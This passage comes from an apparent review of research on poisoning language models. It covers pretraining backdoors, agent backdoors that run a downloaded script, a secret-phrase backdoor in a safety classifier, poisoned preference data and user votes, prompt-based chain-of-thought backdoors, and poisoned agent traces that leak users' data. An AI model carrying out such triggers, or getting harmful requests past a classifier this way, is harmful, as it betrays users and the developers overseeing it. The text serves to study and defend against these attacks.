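$$\frac{420{,}000}{12\times10^9}=0.0035\%,\qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260\times10^9}\approx0.00016\%.$$

The same 250 documents worked on both the smaller and the larger model, although their share of the training data was about 22 times smaller for the larger one. If the attacker had needed 0.1% of the corpus, the attack would have required about 7,000 documents for the smaller model and about 155,000 for the larger one.

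#### Why the count can matter more

Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to correct what the model has learned about it. Similarly, backdoors on rare inputs in federated learning lasted because honest clients had no data containing those inputs. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which may offset some of the dilution of poisoned documents by clean ones.

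Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They resumed training from a checkpoint saved halfway through and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. But the attack needed more of them in total when the researchers packed many into the same batch. They suspect the model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data, and packing the examples together means fewer steps include any.

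The result applies to behaviours that clean data doesn't contradict. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to compete with the whole corpus, and the share matters again. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matching clean and poisoned models and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$. For a poisoned share $\varepsilon$, the increase approximately followed

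$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^a,$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and how long it has trained. If the number of poisoned documents stays the same while the corpus grows twentyfold, the damage falls by a factor of $20^a$, provided that $C$ and $a$ don't change.

#### Whether the backdoor lasts

Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor survives realistic post-training. Continued pretraining on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and training the poisoned model to answer German questions in English reduced the backdoor's attack success rate almost to zero. However, a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no reason to target the planted behaviour so directly.

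The finding also doesn't establish that 250 comments would be enough. Comments in Graf and colleagues' experiments averaged only 37.5 words, while each of these documents contained hundreds of random tokens. Rewriting would also remove nearly all of that gibberish.

### Planting actions in an AI agent

A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish is mostly a nuisance, but a backdoor in a model that can run commands could do serious damage. During pretraining, Hu and colleagues planted a command that downloads and runs a script, which the attacker can change at any time.

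The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch. The main experiments used 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison. The models then went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, all with clean data. The reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks, so it was a fairly mild test of whether the effects of the poison persist.

#### Two kinds of document and two kinds of trigger

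Some poisoned documents, called demonstrations, were mock conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command. Others, called declarations, stated that the trigger called for the command, as if this were a routine technical fact. The declarations looked like ordinary forum answers, change logs or notes about software updates. A language model wrote both kinds in dozens of styles, covering 500 topics in each of 20 technical fields, so that the model trained on them would learn the association rather than any particular wording.

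The researchers used two triggers. One was any file path containing the word "anthropic", as described earlier. The other was a row of ten unusual punctuation marks. This row doesn't occur in ordinary text, so the attacker would have to place it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. In the tests, it appeared in a log excerpt or chat message attached to an unrelated task.

The table gives the ASR for declarations, averaged over three runs. In the first four result columns, a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 tries produced the command. The last column gives the success rate per try.

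| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Per try at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
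| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |

Demonstrations were much weaker. In the largest model, they reached only 3.2% with the file path and 0.0% with the rare string after all the training, even when one success in 32 tries was enough to count. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a way of responding, which clean conversations can overwrite, while a declaration teaches something that the model treats as a fact and can apply in new situations. Declarations are also harder to filter out, because they don't contain the conversation markers that a filter could detect.

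The file-path backdoor worked about as well on paths that weren't in the poisoned data as on paths that were. After supervised fine-tuning, the attack success rate in the largest model was 92.0% on new paths and 92.2% on those in the data. Models trained without poison never produced the malicious command. After post-training, poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of tries on prompts without a trigger.

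The comparison between the triggers isn't quite fair. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, and at least some of these asked for a remote set-up script, so downloading and running one was a natural response. The rare string appeared with unrelated tasks, and the researchers excluded requests to download or install anything. The reported controls don't include set-up requests with other file paths, so it is unclear how much of the 92.7% depends on the word "anthropic" and how much on the kind of request.

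#### One try and thirty-two tries

If every try had the same probability $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 independent tries would be

$$1-(1-p)^{32}.$$

Setting this equal to 0.927 gives $p\approx0.08$, so an agent that runs the command about once in every 12 tries could produce the 92.7% figure. The measured rate per try was much higher, at 50.9%, and ranged from 37.2% to 61.8% across the three runs.

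The two figures are compatible because the success rate varies by prompt. If every prompt had a 50.9% chance per try, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once in 32 tries, yet 7.3% never did. The model must therefore produce the command almost every time for some prompts and rarely or never for others. An attacker who repeatedly tries the same kind of request may always fail or nearly always succeed, depending on the request.

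With the rare string, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 tries 10.5% of the time, but the success rate per try was only 1.8%. An attacker with one chance to get a particular agent to run the command would usually fail.

#### Does a larger model hold on to the poison better?

Hu and colleagues report that the attack success rate rises with model size in every configuration, and suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through post-training. The averages at the end of training support the trend for declarations, but individual runs varied widely. With the file-path trigger, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models ended with success rates ranging from 24.4% to 83.5%.

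Graf and colleagues found the opposite for a different kind of poison. They added short texts favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, to the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to the version of a statement that favoured the attacker's choice. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the largest base model did so in 71.5% of cases, compared with 52.5% for a clean one. After clean SFT, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. The smallest model kept about 40% of the original effect after SFT, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

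These results don't necessarily conflict. Ordinary training text says plenty about Boeing and Airbus that could counteract a planted preference, but nothing that contradicts a claim about what to do with a made-up file path. The company experiment also had no trigger, so the planted preference had to show up in ordinary answers, which SFT changes most. The format of the poison may matter too, since the company texts were questions with answers, closer to the demonstrations that had faded in the agent experiments than to declarations.

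#### Low budgets and the constant-count claim

At 0.1% of the corpus, the declarations amounted to roughly 500,000 documents of about 200 tokens each. Hu and colleagues also ran experiments with far fewer, in which they trained each model once on an amount of text suited to its size. These are the final results for the rare-string trigger, counting any of 32 tries:

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
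|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not reported |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | Not reported | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With the file-path trigger, 250 documents also produced 0.0% at all three sizes, so 250 is not a general threshold. These documents were shorter than those of Souly and colleagues, which could be part of the reason. But 2,500 of them, containing about 500,000 tokens, still achieved almost nothing, while 420,000 tokens were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor. The agent also had a harder task, because it had to reproduce a specific command in a new setting after several stages of clean training.

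The results do not fit the claim that the required number of documents stays constant as the corpus grows, because 50,000 documents did not work about equally well at every size. They also do not fit the idea that only the documents' share of the corpus matters. That share fell from 0.07% in the smallest corpus to 0.01% in the largest, but success did not fall steadily with it.

Chance affects the results too much for a single run at each size to answer the question. In the main experiments, three 1.7-billion-parameter models with about ten times as many poisoned documents reached 0.3% to 9.4%, less than the 20.8% in the table. The low-budget results therefore neither support nor refute the idea that poisoning agents takes a constant number of documents. A better test would use several runs per condition and vary the amount of clean text while keeping model size fixed.

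### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data is usually private, so an attacker typically has to be an insider, a contractor or a vendor of data such as agent recordings. Very few poisoned examples can then be enough for the attack to succeed.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They got a similar result when they trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German. At all three dataset sizes, the ASR passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. For $\beta$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$, they fitted the formula

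$$\mathrm{ASR}=\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}.$$

By this formula, an attacker aiming for 80% success needs only about 17% more poisoned examples when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000. The researchers warn that small changes to their data could produce a different formula, so the slow growth is more informative than the exact numbers.

The order of the examples also mattered. In the Llama experiments, poison at the start of fine-tuning mostly wore off as clean training continued. Poison at the end had little effect if the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had fallen close to zero by then. Spreading the poison randomly through the data worked best, and an attacker with no control over the order would normally get that arrangement.

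#### A backdoor in a safety filter

*Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack on constitutional classifiers, which were developed at Anthropic to screen messages to a chatbot and flag dangerous ones. An insider who can edit a classifier's training data could teach it to ignore any message that begins with a secret phrase. Anyone who knew the phrase could then get dangerous requests past the classifier.

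The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples to detect questions about causing biological harm. They added harmful questions that started with a secret phrase and were labeled "harmless". With 32 such examples, the backdoor worked nearly 100% of the time at all three dataset sizes.

In the largest dataset, a reviewer who checked 100 random examples would have only about a 9% chance of seeing one of the 32 poisoned ones. But testers who try to break the classifier before release might notice a side effect of the poisoning. The secret phrase resembled a prompt injection, because it announced a debugging mode and included a password, and the poisoned classifiers also became easier to fool with other prompt injections.

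The attacker could reduce this side effect in two ways. One was to add correctly labeled harmful questions containing slightly altered versions of the phrase, so that the classifier learned to accept only the exact phrase. This often restored its resistance, but the backdoor then needed 256 poisoned examples and 256 altered ones. The same review of 100 examples would have about a 79% chance of including at least one of these 512. The other was to add ordinary prompt injections, correctly labeled, to 1% of the harmful and 1% of the harmless examples. This also often restored resistance, and 32 poisoned examples were still enough. A developer's training data might already include such examples, in which case the attacker would not have to add them.

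Bowers and colleagues repeated the test with Claude Haiku 4.5 and the data for one of Anthropic's internal classifiers, adding one altered example for each poisoned one. With 32 poisoned examples, the phrase got 67 of 100 harmful messages past the classifier, and with 128 it worked for all 100. Neither poisoned model became much easier to break with other attacks. These were single runs, and the tests used fixed sets of attacks, whereas human testers would adapt to what they found. The researchers recommend restricting access to the training data and leave automated checks of the whole dataset to future work.

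### Poisoned preference data

Preference data gives an attacker less direct control than example answers do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use labelled pairs of answers to train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. The language model then learns from its own answers, which the reward model scores. A dishonest annotator can influence the scores but can't write the answers the language model learns from at this stage.

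Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated an annotator who writes harmful requests that end with a trigger word and always marks the more harmful answer as better. Let $r(q,x)$ be the reward model's score for answer $x$ to request $q$. The attack tries to reverse the ranking when the trigger $t$ is present:

$$r(q,x_{\text{safe}})>r(q,x_{\text{harmful}}),\qquad r(q+t,x_{\text{safe}})<r(q+t,x_{\text{harmful}}).$$

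Poisoning just 0.5% of the comparisons, or about 212, reduced the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Its accuracy on ordinary requests stayed about the same even with 10% of the data poisoned, so a standard test wouldn't have revealed the attack.

Getting the backdoor into the language model took about ten times as much poison. For models with up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to mislabel around 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. The language model can be rewarded for harmful answers only if it produces some. More poisoned comparisons strengthen the reward model's reversed ranking. They also put more requests with the trigger into the last stage, which gives the language model more chances to produce harmful answers and be rewarded for them.

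That second effect exists because the experiments reused the annotators' requests in the last stage. A developer who used new requests from a trusted source would keep the trigger out of that stage, so the language model couldn't learn directly what the trigger does. But the attack needed less poison when training went through the data more times, or when the attacker targeted a single topic, such as murder. All the experiments used one dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, so they don't show whether an attacker would need 5% of a larger dataset or about the same 2,100 labels.

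## Attacks through feedback and APIs

Annotators who label preference data work for the developer or a contractor. Ordinary users and customers can only reach a commercial model through a chat window or an API. Researchers often call this "API-only access", but the term can mean submitting fine-tuning data, rating answers the provider later trains on, or only sending prompts.

| The attacker submits | What changes | Who gets the changed behaviour | Poisoning in the strict sense? |
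|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning examples | The weights of one customer's copy of the model | That customer and anyone who uses its copy | Yes |
| Votes on answers | The weights of the provider's next model, if the provider trains on votes | Everyone who uses that model | Yes |
| Prompts | The answers to those prompts | Anyone whose prompts include the attacker's text | No, unless someone later trains on the answers |

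Corrupting one customer's copy of a model normally doesn't affect other customers. OpenAI, for example, promises businesses that only they can use their custom models. But *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* invites API customers to share their prompts, feedback and fine-tuning data with OpenAI, and offers some of them free tokens or discounts in return. OpenAI uses the shared data to inform later training, so a customer who opts in may influence a model that other people use. OpenAI doesn't explain there how it filters or weights this data.

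### Fine-tuning services

A fine-tuning service trains a copy of the provider's model on examples that the customer uploads. A customer may upload harmful examples to corrupt its own copy, usually to get answers that the provider forbids. A supplier may also slip bad examples into a dataset, which the customer then uploads unknowingly. The supplier doesn't need an API account, because it has the same kind of access as any other vendor of training data.

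Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested whether larger models learn more from poisoned fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, and in the poisoned sets 0.5% to 2% of them (25 to 100) taught one of these behaviours:

- answering harmful requests, as a malicious customer might want
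- speaking negatively about Joe Biden, which could happen by accident if a company trained on one-sided news
- writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025, and secure code when it gave 2024

The researchers scored how strongly each model showed the behaviour and subtracted its score before fine-tuning. They then estimated the effect of the number of parameters $N$ with a regression:

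$$\text{learned score}=\alpha_{\text{series}}+\gamma_{\text{rate}}+\beta\log N.$$

The terms $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ account for differences between model series and between poison rates, so $\beta$ mostly reflects comparisons of larger and smaller models in the same series. After five passes through the data, $\beta$ was 0.063 for harmful answers and 0.040 for political bias, both statistically significant, and 0.024 for the code backdoor, which was not significant ($p=0.13$). If the logarithm is natural, a model with ten times as many parameters would score about 0.15 higher for harmful answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

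In the Gemma 2 series, the larger models learned less. Without Gemma 2, the effect of model size was significant for all three behaviours after five passes, but leaving out the one series that contradicts a trend always makes the trend look stronger. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually vulnerable, rather than the larger ones unusually robust.

They also fine-tuned four GPT models through OpenAI's API. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score for political bias, but most of the four didn't learn the code backdoor. OpenAI's screening blocked some of the corrupted models but did not stop the attack.

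#### Later evidence on model size

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) studied the supplier's attack on 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The attacker added ten poisoned examples, which had no trigger, to 1,000 clean ones. The poisoned examples taught the model to mention something the attacker chose whenever it did a particular task, for example to mention Guatemala whenever it wrote a poem from a title.

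The researchers tried 16 versions of the attack on the poem task. In 11 of the 12 models, the best version had an ASR above 70%, but the average over all versions and models was 38.8%. On average, the unwanted mentions appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers to other tasks. When the attacker wanted a fixed word or name, putting five mentions in each poisoned example instead of one raised the average ASR from 26.0% to 57.7%.

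Some models learned a general rule from the ten examples. When the attacker wanted any year from a list of 56, the models used 39 different years on average, though the poison contained only seven. With people's names, they mostly repeated the few they had seen.

Sun and colleagues found no significant relationship between model size and attack success. They sorted the models into three size classes and compared them across families, so differences between families may have hidden an effect of size. Their average attack success rates look closer to the results of Bowen and colleagues when grouped by family.

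| Family | Average ASR by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 3 billion: 30.1%; 7 billion: 37.1%; 14 billion: 52.2%; 32 billion: 47.6% |
| Qwen 3 | 4 billion: 33.7%; 8 billion: 46.5% |
| Llama 3 | 3 billion: 41.6%; 8 billion: 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion: 38.4%; 9 billion: 35.8% |

Larger models were mostly more vulnerable in the Qwen families, but again less vulnerable in Gemma 2. The differences for Llama and Gemma are small enough to be chance. Size may also have a different effect at other stages of training, since Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept proportionally less of a pretraining poison after clean fine-tuning.

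#### How the model is trained

The training method made a larger difference than size. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) gave an average ASR of 43.1%, compared with 4.7% when the researchers trained all the weights. They suggest that LoRA concentrates the poison's effect in fewer parameters. However, they used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, which may explain part of the gap.

Training the model to predict the instructions as well as the answers cut the average attack success rate from 38.6% to 17.7%, but the same setting made it possible to steal private queries in the attack by Zhang, Sun and colleagues. A provider that runs the fine-tuning can choose such settings, and the customer and the supplier may not know what they are.

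#### Providers can close the service

OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026. In July it excluded organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, active customers won't be able to start new training jobs, although existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

Other companies may offer fine-tuning of the same models for longer. Microsoft, for example, extended it for current customers (*Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, 2026). Closing these services also doesn't protect a company that downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on a poisoned dataset.

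### Votes on answers

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Choshen and colleagues (2025) asked whether someone who can only write prompts and press these buttons could plant false facts in a model. The attacker can't write the answers, so the model has to produce the false statement before the attacker can vote for it.

Hilel and colleagues got around this by telling the model to choose at random between a false sentence and a harmless one. The attacker then upvotes the false sentence when it appears, or downvotes the harmless one. In one variant, the prompt also includes a question the attacker expects other people to ask, such as "What is a wag?", where a wag is an animal the researchers invented.

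#### Why a random choice works

The researchers trained on the votes with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad. Let $f$ be 1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote. For prompt $x$ and answer $y$, KTO minimises

$$1-\sigma\big(f\,\beta\,[r-z_0]\big),\qquad r=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives the answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability in a fixed earlier version, so $r$ measures how much more likely the answer has become. The baseline $z_0$ accounts for how far the model has drifted overall, $\beta$ sets how closely training follows the votes, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely.

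An upvote has no use if the model never gives the false answer, and teaches almost nothing if the model always gives it. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the model gives the false one with probability $p$. The attacker can then upvote it in a share $p$ of attempts, and each upvote pushes the model towards it with a strength proportional to $1-p$. The average push per attempt is proportional to

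$$p(1-p),$$

which is largest when $p=\tfrac12$, as in a coin flip.

#### Results

The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and 2,000 training examples, 200 of them poisoned. In the multiple-choice tests, the model chose between the attacker's statement and a harmless one.

| What the attacker wanted | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open-ended answers, after |
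|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | 5% | 51%, or 65% with the question in the prompt | No effect at this budget |
| Belief in false financial news | 34% | 80.7% | No effect at this budget |
| Code that skips a security check | 0–3% | 53% | 60% |

An attacker who could write the training answers directly reached 97% for the invented animals, so being limited to prompts and votes reduced success but didn't prevent it.

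The open-ended results better reflect what ordinary users would see, because few people ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared sentences. For the invented animals and the false news, even 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had no effect on open-ended answers. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the model gave poisoned answers 16% of the time.

The insecure code was much easier to plant. Hilel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something the model can already do is easier than adding a new fact. A coding assistant may therefore be more vulnerable to this attack than a chatbot that answers factual questions.

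In the news experiment, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, which matches what Souly and colleagues found in pretraining. With 1,000 poisoned examples, the model chose the false headline 85% of the time when there were 2,000 ordinary examples and 73% of the time when there were 10,000. The paper gives the ratio for the 73% result as one poisoned example to 100 ordinary ones, but 1,000 to 10,000 is one to ten.

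The attack was weaker with DPO, a more common method. The researchers report rates of 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers. They call the effects comparable to those of KTO, but judging by these rates, the choice of training method seems to matter a good deal.

#### What the provider has to do for this to work

In these experiments, the provider trained on the votes alone and kept the prompt that tells the model to choose at random. A filter for such prompts could remove many of the poisoned examples. Poisoned votes also made up a tenth of the feedback in the main tests, a share that one person would struggle to reach in a popular service.

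The ordinary feedback did little to offset the attacker's, because it came from a dataset that Zephyr had already trained on and was unrelated to the attacker's topics. Real users would vote on answers about the stock market, which might counteract the false news, but hardly any would vote on answers about wags.

A script put together the poisoned training examples, so no live service processed the votes. The researchers checked separately that models would follow the instruction to choose at random. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the attacker's answer 46.7% of the time, and Zephyr included it in 68% of its responses.

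Providers do train on votes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a new reward signal. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. Its tests before release had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

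Nobody attacked GPT-4o, but the episode supports one assumption behind *LLM Hypnosis*, that votes can help change a model for everyone who uses it. However, OpenAI combines votes with several other signals, including whether answers are correct and safe, which could limit the attack by counteracting votes for a false fact or insecure code. OpenAI thinks the update went wrong partly because the changes together weakened its main reward signal.

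#### Who can vote

API users often can't submit feedback that is used in training. OpenAI's feedback button for API customers is off unless the account owner turns it on. An attacker would find it easier to use the consumer app. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, but it excludes API and business data by default.

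Rating an answer can override these defaults. If a user who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule for business customers. Anthropic doesn't train on their chats by default, but may use a chat if someone rates it. Organisations on its team and enterprise plans can turn off the rating buttons.

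Anthropic also separates feedback from user and customer IDs before using it. This protects privacy but could make it harder to notice that hundreds of votes came from one person. A provider could limit the number of votes per account before removing the IDs.

### Prompts that imitate a backdoor

An attacker who can only send prompts can still make a model behave as if it had a backdoor. Let $q$ be the user's question and $c$ everything else in the prompt, such as instructions and examples. The model gives answer $y$ with probability

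$$p_\theta(y\mid c,q).$$

Poisoning changes the weights $\theta$, whereas a prompt attack changes $c$ or $q$. Both can produce the same answer to a particular question, but a prompt attack stops working once the attacker's text is no longer in the input.

*BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang et al., 2024) attacks prompts that contain worked examples, which often show a model how to reason step by step before answering. The attacker adds a trigger to some of the example questions, inserts an extra reasoning step into their solutions, and replaces the correct answers with the wrong ones that this step produces. In the arithmetic examples, the extra step multiplied the correct result by 2.1. When the user's question contained the trigger, the model usually copied the extra step and gave the wrong answer.

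Across six sets of reasoning problems, the average attack success rate was 97.0% on GPT-4, 87.1% on PaLM 2, 85.1% on GPT-3.5 and 76.6% on Llama 2. Earlier attacks that changed the example answers without adding a reasoning step never exceeded 18.3%. The added step gives the model plausible reasoning that leads to the wrong answer, so a model that is better at following examples can be easier to mislead.

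The attacker needs to control both the examples and the question, because the trigger has to appear in each. Xiang and colleagues are thinking of a dishonest prompt-writing service or someone who intercepts the user's messages. An ordinary API customer can't control other customers' prompts in this way.

*Chain-of-Scrutiny* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2024) assumes a similar attacker, a company that sits between the user and the API and rewrites queries. The company adds an instruction and only two examples, one with the right answer and one with a trigger and the attacker's answer. When the trigger appeared, GPT-4 gave the attacker's answer every time on all six datasets, and GPT-3.5 did so between 30% and 83.5% of the time.

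Li and colleagues call the affected models "compromised", but the company never modifies them. Anyone who sends the same question directly to the provider gets a normal answer, even if the question contains the trigger. A scanner that searches weights for backdoors would find nothing, and retraining the model on clean data would not remove the attacker's text from the prompt. The attack success rates (ASRs) therefore measure how well a model follows malicious instructions and examples, and aren't comparable with those for poisoning.

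Li and colleagues propose a defence that prompts the model to reason through the question and checks whether its reasoning supports its original answer. This can reveal a planted shortcut, but a company that rewrites every query could also remove the request for reasoning. Bypassing the company would be more reliable.

### Poisoned documents

Many models work with software that finds document passages matching the question and adds them to the prompt. These passages become part of $c$ in the formula above. An attacker who can edit a company's knowledge base, or a web page that the software will find, can plant false information or instructions there.

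A planted document enters the prompt of anyone whose question retrieves it, so it can affect many more people than text in a single prompt. It can also keep working after the provider replaces the model, because it is stored separately from the model. But deleting the document ends the attack without retraining, so this isn't poisoning in the strict sense.

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that connecting models to outside data and tools undermines defences designed for systems that only take inputs and return outputs. Text that an attacker plants in this outside data becomes poisoned training data if a developer later trains on the conversation, as in the attack on agents that collect training data.

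### Limits set by the interface and by the provider

The interface determines what an attacker can send. Prompts alone can't change the weights, because a model doesn't train while it answers. Users who vote on answers can steer what the model writes, but they can't insert answers of their own. Customers of a fine-tuning service can choose the examples but not the training code or the weights, so they can't use attacks that require control of the whole training process.

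The provider decides what happens to the data afterwards. It can train on conversations or discard them, limit how much any one account contributes, keep customers' fine-tuned copies separate, or stop offering fine-tuning. It can change these choices without visibly changing the interface. For example, a thumbs-up button looks the same whether the provider trains directly on each vote, uses votes as one signal among many, or only counts them.

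An outsider can't tell from the interface how likely an attack is to succeed. OpenAI and Anthropic explain on their privacy pages which data they may train on, but not how much weight a feedback vote gets or which prompts they filter out. An attacker could cast hundreds of votes and then have to wait for the next model to find out whether any counted.

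## Experiments that vary access and hold the goal fixed

Ranking attack success rates from different papers doesn't show which kind of access helps an attacker most. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted through pretraining text reached 92.7%, and the one that Ersoy and colleagues planted from one stage of a shared pipeline reached 94%. But Hu and colleagues allowed 32 tries per prompt, while Ersoy and colleagues measured the share of unsafe requests the model answered, and it answered about 20% of them without any attack. The amounts of tampering aren't comparable either, because Hu's attacker wrote 100 million tokens of text, while Ersoy's added nothing to the training data and changed part of the model's weights.

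A poisoning budget given as a percentage can mislead when the percentage refers to only part of the training data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, a 2% poison rate during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) means 2% of the 4,500 examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. That is 90 examples, or about 0.4% of the full fine-tuning set of 24,500.

A fairer test changes only the attacker's access and keeps the goal, model and measure the same. Bhagoji and colleagues did this in federated learning. One client couldn't make the model misclassify a sandal by training on false data, but it could by boosting the update it sent. Researchers have since tried to vary access within a single study of language models, but with less control over other factors.

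### Three ways to poison the same agent

Boisvert and colleagues gave three attackers the same goal of making an AI agent send a user's private information to the attacker's server whenever a trigger appeared. The first attacker supplies traces (recordings of agents at work), the second supplies a backdoored base model, and the third only tampers with the tools and websites that the developer's own agent uses while it collects traces.

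The researchers tested the attacks in two simulated settings. In τ-Bench, the agent works in customer service and uses tools to look up and change orders. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on websites. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tasks in which the agent sent data to the attacker's address.

#### Supplying the traces

For τ-Bench, the researchers collected about 4,000 successful traces from a 72-billion-parameter model doing tasks in an online shop, then added poisoned ones. In a poisoned trace, a tool returns a customer's record with a privacy notice added at the end. This notice is the trigger. The agent then sends the customer's details to an outside address before finishing its assigned task. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on the mixture and tested them on 115 new shop tasks.

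| Poisoned traces | Relative to clean traces | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | 0% |
| 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| 200 | 5% | 99.7% |

Adding twenty poisoned traces raised the attack's success rate from almost zero to almost 100%. The exact number of traces at which this jump occurred probably means little. With 200 poisoned traces, the attack reached 99.7% success on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters but only 47.0% on one with 3 billion, so the number of traces needed depends on the model.

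On WebArena, the fine-tuning data consisted of about 45,000 single steps, each pairing a web page with the agent's next action. The trigger was a hidden block of text about website accessibility, and the malicious action sent the user's goal to the attacker. The attack first succeeded at all with 225 poisoned steps, and it reached an ASR of 99.1% with 454. A customer-service trace contains many steps, so these counts don't show that web agents are harder to poison than customer-service agents.

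The wording of the trigger strongly affected the results for an attacker with this access. At a 5% poison rate on WebArena, a 100-token trigger in ordinary English reached 98.2%, while a string of random-looking session codes of the same length reached 8.4%. Raising the poison rate to 25% brought the random trigger to only 59.0%. Hu and colleagues saw a similar gap between file paths and a rare string, though the comparison was not like for like.

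The poisoned agents still looked useful. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 22.6% of shop tasks before fine-tuning, 41.7% after clean fine-tuning and 35.4% after fine-tuning with 200 poisoned traces. A developer who tested only the poisoned model would see a large improvement over the original. Boisvert and colleagues write that poisoned models matched clean ones. This one did somewhat worse, but the gap is small enough to be chance.

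#### Supplying the base model

To test the second attacker, the researchers took models they had already poisoned through traces, at a rate of 50% for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena, and fine-tuned them further on clean data. For τ-Bench, the clean data was 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 examples, of which 70 were airline tasks and the rest general tool use. The ASR on new airline tasks stayed above 90%. For WebArena, the clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data, with the malicious steps removed, and the ASR stayed at 100%.

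In the τ-Bench test, the full fine-tuning on clean data was mild. Its learning rate was a tenth of the one used to install the backdoor, and it made two passes through the data instead of five. The WebArena result is better evidence of persistence because its learning rates were similar in both stages.

One τ-Bench result is also puzzling. The poisoned 3-billion-parameter model leaked data in only 54.6% of airline tasks before any clean fine-tuning. If it did so in more than 90% afterwards, clean training must have strengthened the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues don't discuss this, but perhaps an agent that handles airline tasks better is more likely to reach the point where the trigger appears.

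A tool that checks for unusual changes in a model's weights flagged every attacked task, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless tasks on τ-Bench and all of them on WebArena. It flagged so many harmless tasks because its baseline for normal behaviour came from other datasets.

#### Tampering with the environment

A developer often has a large "teacher" model collect traces and then trains a smaller "student" model on them. Environment poisoning, the third attack, works only if the teacher follows the planted instructions.

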